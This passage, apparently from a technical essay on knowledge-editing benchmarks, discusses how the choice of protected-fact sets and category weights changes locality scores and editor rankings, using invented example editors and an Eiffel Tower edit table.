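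Demotion's low counts partly reflect failed edits. In a larger test of 1,000 edits, demotion brought the target into the top ten 20% of the time, while direct promotion always did. Even among successful edits, 90% of demotions left the same-relation facts undamaged, compared with 23% of direct promotions. The parameter-support set is also harder to compare across methods than the other two sets, because it contains facts about chemists for the promotion methods and facts about Curie for demotion.

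The size of a protected set matters too when one lost fact is enough to count an edit as damaging. For another method, which partly shields other people's answers, Lai and colleagues measured the share of edits that succeeded without damage. It was 64% when they protected at most 500 facts per relation, 33% with at most 5,000 and 30% with all the training facts. A simple calculation shows why such a rule is sensitive to size. If each fact independently has a 0.1% chance of damage, the chance that a set of n facts survives intact is

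P(no damage) = 0.999ⁿ

This is 61% for 500 facts and less than 1% for 5,000. The measured share fell much less steeply, perhaps because the damage is concentrated in certain edits and many relations have fewer facts than the limit. Averaging over facts, as most locality scores do, avoids this problem.

The same displacement could occur in language models, because raising one token's probability lowers others. Under a rule like UniEdit's, an answer could fail because the edit's new answer pushed it out of the top five. Lai and colleagues also tested KGEditor, an editor for knowledge-graph models built on a pretrained language model. It brought the target into the top ten 99% of the time, and 12% of its edits displaced at least one same-relation answer. The size of the effect in an ordinary language model is still unknown.

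### How the weights can decide the ranking

When a benchmark has several categories, its overall score depends on how much weight each one gets. Lai and colleagues found that regularised promotion succeeded without damage in 36% of edits to DistMult. When they weighted every relation equally instead of every edit, the figure rose to 52%, with the same edits and damage criterion.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. Consider two editors with these invented locality scores.

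| Protected facts | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 96% |
| Same relation | 75% | 80% |
| Same subject | 25% | 70% |
| Average weighted 90/9/1 | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| Average weighted equally | 66.7% | 82.0% |

With 90% of the weight on random facts, 9% on same-relation facts and 1% on same-subject facts, editor A leads by 2.7 points. With equal weights, editor B leads by 15.3. If w stands for the weight of each category, the difference between the two is

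A − B = 4 × w(random) − 5 × w(relation) − 45 × w(subject)

Editor A is only four points better than B on random facts but 45 points worse on same-subject facts, so a small increase in the weight of same-subject facts puts B ahead. If same-relation facts stay at 9% of the total, B leads once same-subject facts exceed about 6.5%.

Either set of weights could be reasonable. Nearly all of a model's knowledge is remote from any one edit, which favours weights like 90/9/1. But people who ask about a newly edited subject may well ask other questions about it, so same-subject facts could make up much more than 1% of the questions that matter after an edit. The choice of weights can change which editor scores higher unless one does at least as well as the other in every category.

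Benchmark builders often set the weights without discussing them. In UniEdit, the weights result from choosing randomly among four starting points, which gives facts connected to the edit a far larger share than they would have in a random sample of Wikidata.

### The eight Eiffel Tower facts under every definition

The next table shows which facts each definition would protect after the Rome edit. "Yes" means the model must keep its answer, "No" means the definition does not protect the fact, and "?" means the result depends on the details. The same-subject column follows FINE-KED's rule. The entailment column assumes Rome stays in Italy, and the probability column allows very small changes. The key column assumes questions about the tower begin with its name.

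| Fact | Random question | Same relation and old answer | Same subject | Not entailed | Same probability | Distant text | Different key | UniEdit category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Tower's country | If drawn | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Subject shared |
| (b) Tower's height | If drawn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Subject shared |
| (c) Louvre's city | If drawn | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Relation shared |
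| (d) Rome's country | If drawn | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Object shared |
| (e) Tallest structure in Paris | If drawn | No | No | No | No | ? | ? | Nothing shared |
| (f) Tower's time zone | If drawn | No | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | Subject shared |
| (g) Host city of the 1889 fair | If drawn | ? | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| (h) Symbol for gold | If drawn | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing shared |

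No fact has a "Yes" in every column. Even the chemical symbol for gold, which everyone would call unrelated, is absent from CounterFact's neighbourhood facts and from FINE-KED. The entailment and probability definitions agree most closely, and both leave out the two facts that ought to change, (a) and (e).

Read literally, UniEdit's formulas classify the triple (Paris, tallest structure, Eiffel Tower) as sharing nothing with the edit, because they check only whether its subject and relation match the edit's. In practice, UniEdit's sampling can reach this triple from the tower, because it also draws triples that have the edited subject as their answer. Whichever category the triple falls into, the original answer would count as correct, even though the edit moves the tower out of Paris.

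The category of the fair's host city (g) depends, as in CounterFact, on which relation the database uses for it.

### Scores by category and their cost

If evaluators reported a separate score for each category, readers could see which kinds of facts an editor damages and apply their own weights. When the evaluator has a measure of distance, a curve like RippleBench's serves the same purpose in finer steps. In the invented example, the three scores show that editor A badly disturbs other facts about the edited subject, which an overall score of 97% would hide.

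The cost is a larger test. If an editor preserves a share p of n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 80% locality, a margin of error of two points requires about 1,540 questions. Measuring six categories this precisely would require about 9,200, and a curve with ten distance ranges about 15,400. A margin of five points would require only about 250 questions per category, or 1,500 for all six, but that margin is too wide to distinguish most of the editors in the document study.

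These figures are too low if the questions are not independent. Ten questions about one edit provide less information than ten questions about ten edits, because a bad edit may spoil several answers at once. Facts with the same relation can also succeed or fail together. Lai and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 33% to 39% for regularised promotion by treating the edits as independent. When they allowed for similarities within each relation, the interval was 25% to 50%. Adding more questions about the same few relations would do little to narrow it.

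### The case for one headline number

Publishing a single score also has practical benefits. Someone choosing an editor or adjusting its settings eventually has to rank the options, and six category scores may not produce a ranking. Separate scores also make selective reporting easier, since a research group can emphasise whichever category favours its own editor.

A single score reduces this freedom only if researchers set the protected facts and the weights before they see the results. Lai and colleagues recommend choosing the protected facts before evaluating an editor, and the same reasoning applies to the weights. Researchers also need to set the scoring rule in advance, because Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that it strongly affects how well two benchmarks agree. They can publish the category scores alongside the overall score without adding test questions, although the scores for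 small categories will be imprecise.

An evaluator could also avoid choosing weights by reporting each editor's score in its worst category. Editor A would then score 25% and editor B 70%. But the result would depend heavily on a single category, which may be small or contain misclassified facts such as the tower's country.
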